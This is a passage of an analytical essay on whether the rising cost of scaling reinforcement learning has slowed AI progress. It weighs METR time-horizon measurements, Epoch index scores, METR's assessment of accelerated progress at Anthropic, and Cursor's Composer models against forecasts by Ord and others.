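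You also described how the forecast could fail. RL might stall sooner if developers run out of suitable problems. Or most of the progress might have come from better data and algorithms, in which case reasoning models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed.

Ord was more pessimistic in October 2025. He thought one more tenfold increase in RL compute might bring another jump beyond GPT-5, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He expected less progress from scaling up training, more from longer thinking, and therefore a longer wait for very capable AI. He also thought pretraining compute had stopped growing, so nothing else in training would make up for the lost gains from RL.

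Both forecasts start with a claim about compute that outsiders still can't check, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish how much they use for RL. xAI had apparently reached parity by July 2025. You's timetable had the others following by about the middle of 2026, in which case a slowdown should have begun to show by now.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the pace of progress is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

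GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the model usually finishes much faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large scale-up of RL might bring horizons of eight hours by then, but it didn't, and he saw no very large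 jumps.

Greenblatt's figures give a second estimate of the expected slowdown. While RL was cheap, the doubling time was only about a third shorter than the historical one. If cheap RL caused all of that improvement, the doubling time should have returned to six or seven months once RL stopped being cheap. The allocation model gives a similar answer, since 31% slower progress would lengthen a doubling time of 135 days to about 6.4 months.

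Measured progress sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

METR has changed its tasks because they became too easy for newer models. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the enlarged collection. The November report uses new and harder tasks, so its longest horizons were measured on a different test from GPT-5's.

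*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with the METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. By a crude calculation, going from 50 minutes to that figure in nine months implies a doubling every 3.5 months. Going from there to 27 hours in roughly a year implies one every 4.8 months, which would be a slowdown.

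But this check depends on three readings, and individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size between the old and new tasks, the later doubling time could be anywhere from 3.3 to 9.4 months. The fitted trend is better evidence than the endpoints, although it also combines different sets of tasks.

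Some doublings of the time horizon also take more improvement than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 METR tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Leading models had passed the range by early 2025, so some of the earlier doublings took little improvement. Keeping up the same pace since then has required more improvement, which makes a hidden slowdown less likely.

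### Broader indexes

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released almost 14 months later, scores 150, a rise of about 18 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about 15 months after GPT-5, a rise of about 19 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra.

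Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, which found faster progress among reasoning models, is less useful here. It compared eight types of curve, but only one, a line with a single bend, could represent a slowdown that began after reasoning models arrived. The largest bend in the data probably came when those models arrived, so the analysis could detect an acceleration much more easily than a later slowdown.

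The most direct before-and-after comparison comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks in 2026 with access to internal data. They compared progress since October 2025, which happens to be when Ord published his forecast, with progress from March 2024 until then. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

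Alternative analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic's slow earlier growth on the index may have exaggerated its acceleration, as may any tuning of its models to benchmarks. Still, every estimate is above 1, so none shows a slowdown.

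Part of the increase may have been a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, which appears to have been much larger than its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well, so progress did not slow in either version.

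All of these measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, where RL works best. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Nobody has a comparable series from before parity, so neither result shows that progress on such work has slowed.

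### Cursor's Composer models

General trends can't show what happens to a single model when its RL compute exceeds its pretraining compute. Cursor came closer to testing this with Composer 1.5 in February 2026. It used the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled up RL 20-fold, so post-training used more compute than pretraining.

If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then RL for Composer 1 must already have used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining. The 20-fold increase would then have multiplied total training compute by at least 1.9, so RL was well past the stage at which it could be scaled up greatly while adding little to the total.

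Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which summarises Cursor's announcement, says the new model was better at coding, especially on difficult tasks. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that it scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. So RL was still helping at parity, at least for this model and this kind of work.

This evidence is limited. Cursor measured the improvement largely on its own benchmarks, and coding suits RL unusually well. Composer 1.5 also introduced thinking tokens and learned to summarise its own work, so part of the gain may have come from longer reasoning. Two models also give only two data points, so we would need intermediate scores to know whether the last doubling of RL compute helped as much as the first.

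Parity also means something different for a company that starts from somebody else's base model, because it doesn't pay for pretraining and RL can be most of its training bill from the start. For a developer that pretrains its own models, parity is the point at which more RL begins to compete seriously with a larger base model for funding.

Cursor's later models are even harder to interpret, because more changed at once.

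| Step | Base model | RL | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 to 1.5 | Same | 20 times more | Thinking tokens and self-summaries |
| Composer 1.5 to 2 | Kimi K2.5, with further pretraining | Large-scale | More code in the training data |
| Composer 2 to 2.5 | Same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint | More training | Harder environments and new learning methods |

For Composer 2, Cursor took an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, pretrained it further on code-heavy data, and applied RL in realistic sessions of its own software. Cursor found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after RL, so some of Composer 2's improvement probably came from better pretraining.

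Cursor's *Composer 2.5* credits the model's improvement to a combination of more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. The model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2 and 2.5 started from the same checkpoint, but comparing them can't separate the effect of more compute from that of the new tasks and methods. Cursor could separate the two by training Composer 2 with the old tasks and methods for as long as it trained Composer 2.5.

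### What else grew after 2025

The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't prove that better data and algorithms produced most of the earlier gains in reasoning models. If they did, progress could have stayed rapid for that reason after growth in RL compute slowed, but at least five other inputs also grew, and any of them could have made up for the loss of cheap RL.

The simplest other explanation is growth in total training compute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Such growth would have improved models even with a fixed recipe and a fixed RL share, so it favours neither new ideas nor RL scaling. METR judged that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But RL's share of compute can keep rising while the total grows at a steady rate, so METR's finding doesn't rule out further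 catch-up by RL. Ruling that out would require the number of operations in each stage of training for several successive models.

Larger pretraining runs may also have resumed. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Mythos costs about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If so, part of Anthropic's jump came from ordinary scaling of the base model, and Ord's forecast failed partly because pretraining had not stalled. That part of the jump would support neither new ideas nor catch-up in RL as the explanation. A developer could measure the base model's contribution by applying the same RL recipe, with the same compute, to its old and new base models.

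The evidence from RL environments is more ambiguous. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that Cognition used many more environments and better data to train its coding model SWE-1.6, and that the model kept improving with more training steps. Gains from buying more tasks would favour catch-up scaling, while gains from better ways of making tasks would favour new ideas. A developer could separate the two by training the same model twice with equal compute, once on last year's tasks and once on this year's, and publishing what each set cost.

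If recent gains came from more spending on inference, that would support Ord's view that longer thinking takes over as the main source of progress once RL becomes expensive. METR's results could include such gains, because METR gives agents a token limit but checks that each model had enough tokens. That is sensible for finding out what a model can do, but it lets newer models use more computation per task. However, the analysis of METR data described earlier found no rise in cost relative to human labour, which is evidence against inference as the main cause. A proper test would run old and new models with the same budget per task.

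AI systems now help with AI research. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study tested only one narrow engineering task, and AI research also depends on chips and choosing good experiments.

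METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic as a whole. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this, that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own. METR also thinks other factors contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

If the guess is right, research drove much of the progress in 2026. That would still be little evidence about 2024, when AI systems did far less of the work. It also wouldn't necessarily raise r, since help from AI adds to research effort as well as to progress. A better test would be to give some research teams the newest models and others only older ones for several months, then compare how much each team improved training per unit of compute.

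Developers already hold much of the data needed to separate these causes. Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining, RL and the compute used in each, but to avoid helping competitors it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the full data may not be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.
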